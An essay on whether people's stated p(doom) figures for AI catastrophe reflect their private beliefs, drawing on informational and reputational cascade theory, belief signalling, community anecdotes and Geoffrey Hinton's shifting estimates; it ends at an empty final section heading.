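# Reputational cascades and p(doom): whether stated estimates of AI catastrophe reflect private belief

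## What p(doom) means and how social pressure can change a stated belief

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is the probability a person states that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause an existential catastrophe, which usually includes human extinction and outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future. Researchers, executives, journalists and bloggers state figures from zero to above 99 per cent. No formula produces these figures. Each is a personal judgement, as the journalist Wright (2026) stresses in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, so outsiders have little evidence of what someone believes except what that person says.

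The term p(doom) comes from LessWrong, an online forum of the rationalist community, a loose movement of people who try to reason in explicit probabilities. The earliest known use is in a May 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler, who was writing about the end of the world in general, not about AI. He already suggested that people had consistently overestimated p(doom) because of attention-seeking, marketing and a wish to play the hero.

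Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* describes p(doom) as an inside joke that became prominent in 2023, after AI researchers signed an open letter about the technology's dangers. That year OpenAI also released GPT-4, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, began to warn the public. By October 2026, the economics writer Harford (2026) was calling the term "suddenly mainstream" in *The problem with P(doom)*.

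### One term, several questions

The term p(doom) is widely used but has no fixed meaning. Wright reports two figures from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) at the AI company Anthropic. In September 2026 Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Some time before, he had put existential risk from AI at about 80 per cent. He could have given both figures without changing his mind, because the later one covers only extinction, has a ten-year deadline and is a lower bound. Labelling both as "Hubinger's p(doom)" would wrongly suggest that he had become far less worried.

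Other people's estimates also refer to different outcomes, periods and conditions. Paul Christiano, later head of research at the US AI Safety Institute, published several figures in 2023, including about 20 per cent for an AI takeover and about 50 per cent for humanity having irreversibly damaged its future, by whatever route, within ten years of building powerful AI. According to King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, the podcaster Lex Fridman's 10 per cent apparently refers to AI killing everyone at any point in the future. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave a figure of 50 per cent that assumes someone creates superintelligence.

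*Taboo P(doom)*, a LessWrong post, objects that people discuss extinction and loss of control as a single quantity, though the two should start from quite different probabilities. The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, avoids this problem by stating at the outset that he means extinction. Harford recommends the approach of the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who asks forecasters to name a measurable event and a deadline. Tetlock is now part of a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of specified disasters. Their estimates, which may be wrong but refer to a clearly defined event, put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5 per cent by 2030 and under 5 per cent by 2050.

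Because p(doom) is loosely defined, a gap between two estimates is not a sign of social pressure until someone has checked that both use the same definition. A speaker can also choose the definition that gives a number the audience will like, without saying anything false.

### The private estimate and the stated estimate

Harford lists small talk, attention and reputation among the reasons people forecast aloud, alongside the wish to make better decisions. He retells a story about Louis XI of France, who meant to execute his astrologer but first asked him to predict when he, the astrologer, would die. The astrologer saved his life by answering that he would die three days before the king. His forecast specified an event and a date, but Louis could not learn from it what the astrologer believed.

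In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein build a theory on the gap between a person's private judgement of a risk and the judgement the person gives in public. They describe an official who reads the science on a waste dump and concludes that the dump is harmless, but still expresses concern in speeches to avoid looking callous. For AI, the private estimate is the probability of catastrophe a person believes, and the stated estimate is the one they give to a particular audience.

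The usual term for misstating one's real view under social pressure is preference falsification, from Kuran's 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*. Kuran and Sunstein use that term for misstated wants and call a misstated belief about risk "knowledge falsification". The distinction matters little for p(doom), so the better-known term can cover both. It doesn't imply wrongdoing, since a novice who goes along with the experts in a meeting despite private doubts is also falsifying in this sense, perhaps to everyone's benefit.

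In the extreme case, a person states the opposite of what they believe. In milder cases, they keep quiet about a doubt or present mild concern as intense fear. They may do so simply to avoid the long explanations expected of people who dissent but not of those who agree. Some people adjust what they say before any pressure exists, in case opinion later turns against their view.

Social pressure can push a stated p(doom) up or down, depending on the audience. Kuran and Sunstein imagine a graduate student who plays down a toxic spill to her sceptical advisers and then exaggerates it to reporters, so that neither statement matches her belief. A researcher who privately thinks 5 per cent might likewise say 15 per cent to colleagues who consider low figures complacent, and 1 per cent to a hiring committee that regards the subject as science fiction.

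Most people have several audiences at once, and they weigh what Kuran calls reputational utility. *Cascade Effects in Heterogeneous Populations* (Neill, 2005) summarises this as the net benefit from everyone's approval and disapproval. Someone with alarmed colleagues and sceptical managers may do best by stating a figure in between, and if many people are in that position, their stated figures will bunch together even though no private estimate has changed. An extreme figure doesn't prove sincerity either, because, as Kuran and Sunstein point out, some people enjoy general disapproval when it comes with admiration, or even leadership, inside a dissident group.

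### Informational cascades

A person can also move towards the crowd in good faith, because other people's beliefs are evidence, particularly for someone who has little of their own. This is the informational motive. Gowers writes that he used to worry more about climate change than about AI, but knew that many very intelligent people disagreed with him and that he had thought much less about AI. He responded by studying the question himself. If he had simply adopted his colleagues' view, and others had then counted him as one more informed opinion, he would have been part of an informational cascade, in which people set aside their own evidence because they infer more from what earlier people said or did.

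*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) gives the standard model. In a version about AI, suppose the danger is equally likely to be high or low, and people take turns announcing which they think it is. Each person has a private clue that is right two times in three. Everyone hears the earlier announcements, but nobody sees anyone else's clue.

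Ann speaks first. She has only her own clue, so she announces what it indicates, say "high". Bob can work out her clue from her announcement. If his own clue also indicates "high", he says "high" too. If it indicates "low", the two clues cancel exactly and he tosses a coin.

Carol has now heard "high" twice, and her own clue points to "low". She can weigh the evidence in odds:

- Ann's announcement is twice as likely if the danger is high as if it is low, which gives odds of 2 to 1.
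- Bob's announcement is weaker evidence, because he may have tossed a coin. After Ann's "high", he says "high" five times in six if the danger is high and four times in six if it is low, which multiplies the odds by 5/4.
- Carol's own clue halves them.

The odds that the danger is high are therefore 2 × 5/4 × 1/2 = 5/4, a probability of 5/9 (about 56 per cent). Carol says "high" against her own clue, and she is right to, given what she knows. Dan, who speaks fourth, learns nothing from her answer because she would have said "high" whatever her clue. He is in the same position she was in, as is everyone after him, so a hundred people end up saying "high" on the basis of Ann's clue and perhaps Bob's.

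If each clue has a chance p of being right, the chance that the crowd settles on the right answer is p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)]. When p is two-thirds, this is 5/7, or about 71 per cent. One person with one clue would be right 67 per cent of the time, so listening to everyone else adds very little. If people showed each other their clues and not just their conclusions, a large crowd would almost always be right.

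Such agreement breaks easily. Suppose the fiftieth speaker publishes a clue that points to "low". The public odds drop from 5/2 to 5/4, and the next speaker will say "low" if their own clue also points that way.

A serious objection to applying any of this to p(doom) is that p(doom) is a number, whereas Ann and Bob chose between two words. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains that cascades do not form when answers can vary continuously and shift with every clue. Had they given numbers, Ann would have said 67 per cent, Bob 80 and Carol 67, and Dan could have worked out all three clues from their answers. On this argument, a cluster of numerical estimates should not be a cascade.

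I would not put full weight on that objection, for two reasons that bear on real figures.

People round their figures to 5, 10 or 50 per cent, and the same 2021 review shows that a cascade still eventually forms when people choose from a limited set of evenly spaced answers. Dan can work back to the clues only if he knows how much of each figure comes from the speaker's own reasoning. *My P(doom) is 17.42%*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives 42.22 per cent for its author's own reasoning and 17.42 per cent after allowing for other people's views. If a speaker gives one figure without saying which kind it is, listeners may count the same evidence twice. Even *In partial defence of p(doom)*, which argues for keeping the term, concedes that "outside-view cascades" surround it.

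### Reputational and availability cascades

In a reputational cascade, people publicly go along with a view to win approval or avoid censure, whatever they privately believe. Kuran and Sunstein give the example of a waste spill. Journalists and politicians denounce the firm responsible, and the first people to notice join in because it makes them look virtuous. This makes the change in public mood more noticeable, so more people join for the same reason. The process ends when it has reached everyone who cares enough about their reputation, and in the pure case nobody's private judgement of the spill has changed.

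A reputational cascade depends on people differing in how closely they follow the news and how much they mind disapproval. If everyone were alike, they would all shift at once. The same is true of informational cascades, where Kuran and Sunstein call a simultaneous move "a sudden collective shift by independent actors". Timing is therefore only a rough clue to the cause, since people don't all read the same news at the same time.

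Conformity enforced by sanctions is usually harder to dislodge than an informational cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues argued in 1992 that sanctions produce a rigid conformity that withstands small shocks and grows stronger the longer it lasts. There are exceptions. In Solomon Asch's experiments on judging the length of lines, many subjects repeated an obviously wrong answer that everyone else had given, but far fewer did so when even one other person disagreed with the group. In Kuran's threshold model, where each person speaks out once enough others have, public agreement can also collapse very quickly.

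Neill adds that an unpopular norm can last because people infer what others want from what others do. If early conformists hide their preferences, later ones conform to a majority that does not exist. Most members of the group then misjudge what most other members believe, which social psychologists call pluralistic ignorance.

Kuran and Sunstein think purely informational and purely reputational cascades are both rare. They call the usual mixture an availability cascade, in which a belief gains plausibility as people repeat it. It draws on the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event likely when examples come easily to mind. A striking event typically starts the cascade, and campaigners they call availability entrepreneurs may help it spread. P(doom) is well suited to this process because a single memorable percentage is easy to repeat.

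A belief that spreads through social pressure can still be true. Kuran and Sunstein chose cases they regarded as scares over minor risks, including Love Canal, a contaminated neighbourhood in New York State, and Alar, a chemical growers used on apples. But they grant that such campaigns often bring neglected problems to light. They also describe the reverse case, in which people who are privately convinced of a danger pretend to be calm because they fear a powerful newspaper columnist, and most of society ends up dismissing a grave risk.

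### Four explanations of agreement

A cascade is only one possible reason why many people in a group state similar figures for p(doom). They may have seen the same evidence and drawn the same conclusion from it. The similarity may also come from selection. An organisation that works on AI risk attracts applicants who already fear it, and those who stop believing in the danger tend to leave. Selection can produce agreement without anyone changing their mind to fit the group or hiding what they believe.

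Shared evidence, informational cascades, reputational pressure and selection can each produce the same cluster of estimates, but an observer should find different accompanying evidence in each case.

| Explanation | Anonymous and signed answers | Guesses about colleagues' views | Sudden changes in what people say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared evidence | The same | Roughly right, if people know what their colleagues have read | Follow important news; private estimates move too, by about as much as the news warrants |
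| Informational cascade | The same, though people's own unadjusted estimates are more scattered | Right about the figures, wrong about how much independent evidence lies behind them | Can follow minor news or one well-informed dissenter; private estimates move too |
| Reputational pressure | Different, with signed answers closer to what the audience approves | Too close to the publicly approved figure | Can follow a fall in the cost of speaking, with no change in anonymous answers |
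| Selection | The same for any one person; averages differ between groups | Good within the group, poor about people outside it | Group averages move when people join or leave; individual estimates stay put |

Comparing anonymous answers with signed ones is the most direct test of reputational pressure. Kuran and Sunstein use the same contrast when they define falsified support for a policy as support beyond what a secret ballot would find. The test works best when the same people answer both ways. An anonymous survey may attract different people from those who speak in public, and that difference can create a gap that looks like the effect of pressure. Respondents also don't always trust a promise of anonymity, especially in an office of twenty people.

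Reputational pressure can shape estimates of p(doom) even when people's private and public estimates match. Suppose that doubters in some group kept quiet for years to protect their standing. Newcomers heard only high figures, took them for the honest judgement of well-informed people, and raised their own estimates. An anonymous survey of those newcomers would match their public statements, because they mean what they say. But reputational pressure would still have influenced their estimates by keeping contrary evidence from them. Similarly, estimates can end up too low in a group whose worried members kept quiet.

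## How p(doom) became a sign of membership and seriousness

People who work on AI safety around San Francisco often open conversations at parties by asking for each other's p(doom), or "What are your timelines?", meaning how soon they expect AI to reach some level of ability. *Among the AI Doomsayers* (Marantz, 2024), a *New Yorker* article, describes one such gathering, a dinner at the Berkeley home of Katja Grace, lead researcher at the non-profit AI Impacts. The cryptographer Paul Crowley put his p(doom) well above 80 per cent. The other guests were wary of committing to a number and deferred to Grace, who would say only that hers was between 10 and 90 per cent.

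Nobody rushed to match Crowley. One guest asked whether intelligence is dangerous in itself, and Marantz found the group patient about revisiting basic assumptions. The presence of a magazine reporter may have made them more careful, but they don't seem to punish low figures.

In *The doom scale*, Levin, an executive at an AI start-up, describes a less comfortable experience. She had heard the question many times in almost a year in Silicon Valley. At a house party in a San Francisco mansion, a product manager said her own figure was 35 and a researcher's was 60, then recited those of Elon Musk, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the field's best-known pessimist and a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Levin wondered whether "doom" meant extinction, mass unemployment or an economic crisis. When someone asked for her number again, she felt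 she had to answer and settled on "maybe twenty", which she calls relatively low and attributes to her optimistic nature.

Levin describes pressure to give a number, but not pressure to give a high one. Since nobody had told her what the number measured, she had little to go on besides the figures she had just heard, which were high enough to make 20 per cent sound optimistic.

### Public rankings

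The product manager's recital resembles lists that anyone can find online. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, publishes a *List of p(doom) values* that ranks named people from most to least pessimistic. Roman Yampolskiy, a safety researcher, and Yudkowsky come first. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who thinks an asteroid is more likely than AI to wipe us out, is near the bottom.

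PauseAI's list of p(doom) estimates includes familiar dangers for comparison. Ten trigger pulls at Russian roulette, a risk of about 84 per cent with a six-chamber revolver and a fresh spin each time, appear just below Yudkowsky. A single pull, about 17 per cent, appears just below Amodei. A year of weekly BASE jumping is further down, and the yearly risk of a shark attack is last.

PauseAI warns that people define doom differently and often give no time span. But a ranking makes sense only if everyone on it answered the same question, and the format encourages readers to forget the warning. A French counterpart from Pause IA is titled *Classement p(doom) des scientifiques* ("p(doom) ranking of scientists").

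Yudkowsky dislikes the practice of quoting a p(doom). *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls a single probability defeatist. One person may give a high figure because they think humanity cannot prevent a catastrophe, and another because they think humanity could but won't. They disagree about almost everything that matters for policy, yet they would appear together on a list of estimates. Yudkowsky has suggested instead asking people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.

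Because of these lists, anyone well known who gives a figure in an interview can now foresee whose names will appear next to theirs. PauseAI ends its page by inviting readers to join, however high their own p(doom) is, so the ranking is also a recruitment tool.

### The argument that a high figure is an in-group signal

Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* argues that the term has become a shibboleth, a word that shows who is an insider. People worried about AI celebrate when someone powerful uses it. King also argues that many people have begun to use a high figure as an in-group signal or a conversation-starter, which he thinks corrupts any honest discussion of the probability.

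He offers little evidence for either claim. He calls the post "complete speculation", informed by a lot of arguing on Twitter, and his only example is a joke he saw there and could not find again. The joke was that too low a p(doom) now gets you barred from the "cuddle pile" of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much of its effort into AI risk.

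King's main concern is that this hurts the cause. Once people who worry about AI look like a single tribe, opponents can dismiss them all when one makes a bad argument. Most people already find explicit probabilities odd, and he thinks that attaching one to an odd-sounding claim leads listeners to reject both. He would tell a general audience that AI is risky, without giving a number.

One reader replied that the belief that AI may well kill everyone marks out the group far more strongly than the word does. King answered that people react to phrases more than to ideas, citing Republicans who accept drug legalisation when someone puts it in right-wing terms. He may be right about the word, but the reader's objection seriously weakens his claim about high figures. If a group consists of people who think AI is very dangerous, its members will state high figures whether or not they want to signal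 anything.

A small dispute on the Effective Altruism Forum provides stronger evidence that people read the figure as a mark of seriousness. A developer who had built a search tool for 392 podcast episodes, mostly about AI safety, posted a summary of the p(doom) figures it found. The developer gave the range as 10 to 99 per cent and described the philosopher William MacAskill's 10 to 20 per cent as among the lowest estimates "in serious circles". Readers objected that this made anyone with a lower figure sound unserious, and that people who appear on such podcasts are already more worried than most. The developer agreed that the wording was sloppy and said it had come from MacAskill's own remarks.

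Other commenters argue that the link between high estimates and seriousness is justified. One reports that arguments for a low p(doom) rarely address the strongest arguments for the risk, and that optimism tends to accompany misunderstanding of the debate. This may be true, but the belief also gives people with low estimates a reason to keep quiet, because listeners may assume from the number alone that they haven't read the arguments.

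A writer on LessWrong makes a related complaint about people announcing that their p(doom) has gone up or down whenever a new experiment comes out. The writer argues that gossip carries very little information, so the direction of the change spreads and the reasons get lost. The number then becomes part of a person's identity and reflects less of what they know about AI. The writer would prefer people to discuss what the experiment revealed about how models learn, and suggests keeping p(doom) to under 5 per cent of conversation.

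A reader disagreed, saying that a p(doom) below 20 per cent would lead to very different choices about what to work on, and that hearing someone's figure is a quick way to find out what they have considered and what they have missed. A figure can help in this way when two people go on to compare their reasons, but it helps much less in a post that only announces a changed estimate.

### The dispute over "doomer"

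Outsiders call people with high estimates "doomers". King counts the word among the short insults that beat complicated arguments in public debate. In a longer case against it, also on the Effective Altruism Forum, the writer objects that it turns a conclusion ("given what I have read, I think this is likely") into a kind of person. People find it hard to reconsider a belief once it is part of their identity, and beliefs about AI already cluster among friends, so a label makes it easy to divide the field into tribes. The writer suggests saying "AI pessimist" or stating the probability instead.

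The word "doomer" isn't precise either. This writer had taken it to mean someone whose p(doom) was above roughly 80 per cent, then asked a few people at a party and found that they used it differently. In *On being wrong about AI*, published in December 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson applied it to people whose estimates ran from 10 to 95 per cent.

Some people don't take "doomer" as an insult. Marantz reports that pessimists may use the word for themselves when they feel especially panicky, and other groups have adopted hostile names before. But people who do find it insulting have a reason to state a lower p(doom) to outsiders. Among friends who share the label, people may instead have a reason to state a higher one, since outside disapproval can earn admiration inside a dissident group, as Kuran and Sunstein observed.

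### What a listener can infer from a high figure

A person's stated p(doom) can indicate whether they belong to the AI safety community. Suppose 100 people attend an event and 20 of them are members. If half of the members and 5 per cent of everyone else would state a p(doom) of 30 per cent or more, then 10 of the 14 people who would give such an estimate are members.

You meet a stranger who puts p(doom) at 30 per cent. Before you heard the figure, the chance that the stranger was a member was 20 per cent. Now it is 10 out of 14, or about 71 per cent. If the stranger had given a lower figure, the chance would have dropped to 10 out of 86, or about 12 per cent.

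A member who privately believes 10 per cent but wants other members to recognise them therefore has something to gain by saying 30, and so does an outsider. Suppose high figures start to win attention and a quarter of the non-members now state one. The room then has 10 members and 20 non-members who state high figures, so the chance that a stranger who says "thirty per cent" is a member falls to one in three. High figures used to be ten times as common among members as among non-members, and after the copying they are only twice as common.

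How well a high figure indicates membership also depends on the setting. If the original rates held in a national audience where one person in a thousand is a member, 50 members and 4,995 others out of 100,000 people would give a high figure. Someone who gave one would have only a 1 per cent chance of being a member. A high p(doom) works as a sign of membership at a San Francisco house party because members there are common enough to look for, but not so common that you would assume everyone is one.

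These results do not depend on why the members state high figures. The listener would arrive at the same 71 per cent whether all ten were sincere or six were sincere and four rounded up to fit in. Evidence that a high p(doom) identifies members therefore does not show that anyone has misstated a belief. Only a comparison of anonymous with signed answers could show that.

### Beliefs that work as signals

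A badge becomes worthless if outsiders can easily copy it. In biology, the usual explanation for why a signal isn't copied this way is that it is a burden to carry. Hear This Idea's *Dan Williams on Political Misinformation, Self-Delusion, and Signalling*, the notes to a podcast interview with the philosopher, gives the example of a peacock's tail. The tail is heavy and attracts predators, so only a strong, healthy bird can survive with one, and peahens can rely on it as a sign of health.

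In *Signalling, commitment, and strategic absurdities*, Williams applies this kind of reasoning to beliefs. He hypothesizes that groups often embrace beliefs because outsiders find them absurd. Professing such a belief makes outsiders respect you less, so people who aren't committed to the group have little reason to do it.

A high p(doom) fits part of this account. For years it sounded absurd to most people, and anyone who stated one in an ordinary workplace risked looking foolish. That would have kept the share of outsiders who copied it low, nearer to 5 per cent than to a quarter. If Williams's account applies, a high figure should become a weaker sign of membership as the subject becomes respectable, because outsiders can then state it without embarrassment. But the account fits poorly in another respect, because Williams set out to explain beliefs that are badly out of line with reality.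 Whether a high p(doom) is such a belief is in dispute, and ridicule from outsiders can't settle it.

In *A tribal mind*, the philosopher Funkhouser (2020) offers a broader theory, in which the beliefs need not be absurd. People lean towards beliefs that their group welcomes, and he argues that some of these beliefs serve to be noticed by other people and influence how they behave, chiefly to the believer's advantage. His examples include religious belief and the denial of climate change. In the blog post *Thoughts for Sale*, he compares such beliefs to a red traffic light, which exists only to communicate.

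King does not distinguish between two ways a high p(doom) could reveal membership. It could do so without being meant to, as smoke reveals a fire, because members have read the same arguments and found them convincing. Or people could hold the high figure partly because of what others will infer about them from it, and Funkhouser's theory applies only in this second case.

Funkhouser thinks people who signal through their beliefs sincerely hold them. His book project *The Signaling Mind* describes these states as both genuine beliefs and literal signals. *Evolutionary psychology, learning, and belief signaling* (Funkhouser, 2021) adds that they are subject to other norms besides truth and rational support. Such beliefs differ from preference falsification, and an anonymous survey would not expose them, because social reward has already shaped the private estimate.

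Being wrong usually harms the believer, which limits how far beliefs can drift from the truth. Funkhouser's example is someone whose scepticism about Covid pleases their friends but also leads them to refuse the vaccine. A mistaken p(doom) has less direct consequences, because a person's estimate has almost no effect on whether AI kills them. Their social circle can therefore sway this estimate more easily than it sways most beliefs.

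Some people do act on their estimates. Levin writes of acquaintances with high figures who run through their money and tell relatives not to save. At her party, the product manager joked that the researcher at 60 per cent had just bought a Tesla, so perhaps he didn't really expect extinction. But it is hard to infer belief from behaviour like this, since someone who expected the world to end might well decide to enjoy a new car.

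Another philosopher has objected that Funkhouser's theory leaves out states that fall short of full belief. This correction is useful for understanding Levin's "maybe twenty". She gave that number on the spot because someone insisted, so it may not have been a settled belief. It would be odd to call it either false or a considered estimate.

### First-hand accounts of pressure

The most specific testimony comes from the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*. It concerns how the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had estimated the risk, by splitting the catastrophe into steps that must all occur and multiplying their probabilities. This method tends to produce lower totals. Five steps at 80 per cent each, for example, come to 33 per cent. Soares argued that the method is biased, and Sempere felt that the people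 around him expected him simply to accept this. He wanted to give the criticism some weight while allowing that the danger might really require several separate things to go wrong.

His own estimate was about 10 per cent, so he took the risk seriously. He noticed that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area tend to raise their estimates, and he suspected that leaders of the movement there treat high estimates as the rational ones, which rewards newcomers for raising theirs. Newcomers might equally be learning from better-informed people, or might have moved because they were already worried.

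Sempere describes another mechanism, one that doesn't require social pressure. People who find the case for AI risk silly rarely spend years rebutting it, so the best sceptical arguments may never get written. He cautions that his account is largely a reaction to views he picked up between 2016 and 2019, which perhaps nobody holds any more.

A commenter who shared Soares's view agreed that Sempere was right to resist his friends if they really treated the criticism as beyond dispute. But the commenter thought that stronger pressure came from society at large, where the idea of AI overthrowing humanity sounds like science fiction, and that it took time and like-minded company to consider the idea fairly. On this view, newcomers to the Bay Area may raise their estimates because they have escaped that pressure rather than because they feel a new pressure to conform.

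A campaigner for a pause in AI development put the chance of the worst outcomes at 20 to 40 per cent in 2023, but later felt it was more like 60. She attributes some of the rise to news but most of it to feeling frightened and powerless every day, and she assumes the same has happened to people who have worked on the problem for longer. She also suspects that some people need a figure above 90 per cent because their libertarian politics would otherwise keep them from supporting regulation.

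Someone with several years in the AI safety community, mostly outside the Bay Area, replied that they did not recognise this description. In their experience, people very commonly say that even a 1, 5 or 10 per cent risk would justify taking the problem seriously. A brief search found nobody arguing that a risk of 10 to 25 per cent was not worth acting on. The campaigner answered that a wider circle would naturally include more low estimates. If the reply is right about most of the community, it considerably weakens the case that stated estimates are inflated, because a member can say 5 per cent and still be fully committed.

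Not everyone reports strong pressure to state a high p(doom). In a LessWrong discussion of whether people overstate their concern, one participant reported being judged for having a high p(doom). A mostly sceptical writer on the Effective Altruism Forum said that others had largely ignored his arguments but that he did not feel massive social pressure. A commenter pointed out that the writer's own estimate was close to the community's median, and that people whose estimates are thousands of times lower might have a different experience.

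The LessWrong discussion also raised a motive for exaggeration unrelated to belonging. Suppose you believe 10 per cent and your friend believes 1 per cent. If you expect your friend to move halfway towards whatever you say, you can bring them to 10 per cent by saying 19. A commenter on Sempere's essay described doing something like what the friend does, marking down the high estimates of better-informed people. If enough listeners do that, speakers have a reason to inflate their figures. Another forum member agreed that the incentive could exist but had not seen anyone act on it.

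All of this evidence is anecdotal. It comes from a handful of people who chose to write about their experience, most of them in forums where the subject is already popular. People who gave in to pressure have little reason to announce it, and people who left the community have mostly stopped posting there. The accounts also come largely from people who could speak freely, whereas staff at AI companies have employers to consider. Nobody has counted how often members and outsiders state high figures, so the rates in the worked example are invented. The accounts are good evidence that some people have felt pressure to give higher figures in some places and lower ones in others, but they don't show how many people changed their figures or by how much.

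### How the circle decides what counts as extreme

Aaronson understood that some members of the rationalist community disliked his p(doom) of "merely" 2 per cent. He joked that he had taken the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of the roughly 50 per cent that his rationalist friends might consider sane and the 0.1 per cent that his other friends might, so that both camps would sneer at him equally. That calculation gives 2.2 per cent. The joke describes the position of anyone who has to face two audiences that consider each other mad, though it doesn't show how he reached his figure.

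Part of the quarrel was about definitions. Aaronson's 2 per cent was his estimate for one classic scenario, in which a superintelligent machine destroys humanity in pursuit of some trivial goal. He gave a much higher chance to an existential catastrophe in which AI plays some causal part. His critics had compared the 2 per cent with their own estimates for a broader question.

The same number can also mean different things to insiders and outsiders. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) calls the researchers' way of talking a "probabilistic dialect". Inside an AI lab, 10 per cent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented, but most other people hear it as they would a one-in-ten chance that their plane will crash. An insider who says 10 per cent intending to sound moderate may still horrify the public.

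Gowers, who is at the edge of the community, made a similar observation in October 2026. He imagined coming to believe that there was a 30 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within five years, and remarked that in some circles this "is not an extreme position". Aaronson's other friends might accept a figure of about 0.1 per cent as sane.

Gowers also admits that he had avoided thinking hard about the risk for a reason unrelated to his reputation. He feared the duties that would follow if he became convinced, and wondered how he would face his one-year-old grandson if he then did little about it. Long ago he had avoided Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* for the same reason, having heard that nobody could read it and go on eating meat. People who avoid the subject like this keep whatever low estimate they started with, and are largely absent from the circles where others share their estimates.

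In January 2025 Gowers recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, but it was never released, so his doubts went unheard. He guesses that this was partly because he took the risk much less seriously than Yudkowsky did, but more because he had only beginner's objections to offer, though there were also problems with the sound. He now agrees that his arguments at the time were the kind that make well-read people roll their eyes.

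## Geoffrey Hinton's two estimates and the cluster of public figures near 10 per cent

Geoffrey Hinton usually puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. In June 2024, he answered questions for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. About 38 minutes into the recording, he said he actually thought the risk was more than 50 per cent. He explained that he did not give that figure "because there are other people who think it's less". Once he also took account of the opinions of everybody he knew, 10 to 20 per cent seemed plausible.

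A person's independent impression is the estimate they reach from their own reasoning, and their all-things-considered estimate is the one they hold after adjusting for what others think. Taken at his word, Hinton had an independent impression above 50 per cent and an all-things-considered estimate of 10 to 20 per cent. An Effective Altruism Forum author made a similar adjustment to their p(doom), from 42.22 per cent to 17.42 per cent.

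Hinton had also sounded pessimistic earlier, in January 2024, when he spoke by video to a University of Chicago course called Are We Doomed? Galchen, who described the lecture in the *New Yorker*, found him cheerful and apparently certain that everything would soon go terribly wrong. He told the students he had timed his life perfectly, because he would die before the end. The remark was a joke, not an estimate, but it seems more consistent with an estimate of 50 per cent than one of 15.

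### What Hinton has said since

In December 2024 a presenter on BBC Radio 4 reminded Hinton that he had once put the chance of extinction within 30 years at 10 per cent, and asked whether that had changed. According to *‘Godfather of AI’ Revises His Odds of AI Destroying Humanity* (2024), he replied, "Not really, 10 to 20". He accepted that this was an increase only after the presenter pointed it out. News outlets including Madhyamam (*AI could pose an existential threat*) reported that he had raised his estimate, but he had given METR the same range six months earlier.

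Hinton has given the number less and less weight. In an April 2025 interview reported by Fortune, he said he happened to agree with Elon Musk on 10 to 20 per cent, but called it a wild guess. That July, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he put the chance of catastrophic harm at 20 per cent within 20 years and described all such numbers as gut feelings. In December, on CNN's *State of the Union* (2025), he made a conditional statement: "If we can't figure out a solution, we will be toast."

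In August 2026 a CNN presenter quoted Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent to him and asked whether he had become more or less worried (CNN, 2026). Hinton did not repeat the range or give a new one, and said that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". He said he was a little less scared than a year before, because he had come to think that people might be able to build AIs that care more about humans than about themselves.

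A month later he told the BBC's *Newsnight* that 10 per cent seemed a not unreasonable estimate and that 1 per cent would be silly, though nobody knew how to work it out. 凤凰网科技 (2026), in *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* ("'AI godfather' Hinton: AI disaster is getting closer"), also reports that he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now thinks it is perhaps ten or less.

That September, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, objected that the figure was "not grounded on science". 澎湃新闻 (2026), in *我爱辛顿，但我恨他的预测* ("I love Hinton, but I hate his predictions"), summarised his complaint as being that one famous scientist's intuition misleads the public once it carries authority. Hinton replied that he was not predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re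 creating alien beings’*).

That reply helps to explain why the number has barely moved. Hinton seems to use 10 to 20 per cent to mean "far too high to ignore". A 15 per cent risk spread evenly over 30 years is about 0.5 per cent a year, while the same risk over ten years is about 1.6 per cent a year. If he were calculating his estimate, keeping the same total over a much shorter period would mean that he thought the yearly risk had tripled, even though he felt slightly less scared.

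### Deference or falsification

Hinton could have stated the same 10 to 20 per cent in 2024 whether he was deferring honestly or falsifying. If he was deferring honestly, he believed that figure, treated his own impression as one piece of evidence among many, and would have been willing to bet at those odds. If he was falsifying, he believed the risk was more than 50 per cent and gave a lower figure to protect his credibility.

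Hinton's wording fits both accounts. "I actually think" sounds like a statement of belief, and "I don't say that" sounds like he is holding back. But he cited other people's opinions as a reason the lower range was plausible, and he mentioned no downside to stating the higher one.

He also had little reason to fear an employer. He told Zhao (2025) that he had always planned to retire at 75, but timed his departure from Google so that he could speak freely to the *New York Times* on 1 May 2023. Nor is he generally afraid of causing offence, since he called the US president "a corrupt, senile felon" in the same interview where he answered Huang. He may still mind looking eccentric to his colleagues, though, and he disclosed the higher figure to an audience of safety specialists, who were unlikely to find it shocking.

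If Hinton is deferring to well-informed peers, his estimate should change when they change their minds but stay the same across audiences, whereas a falsified estimate should change with the audience. He gave 10 to 20 per cent both to METR's specialists and to the general audiences of the BBC and CBS, and he told the specialists openly how he had reached it. Honest deference is the better explanation, though he may also have been somewhat reticent.

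### Whether to defer

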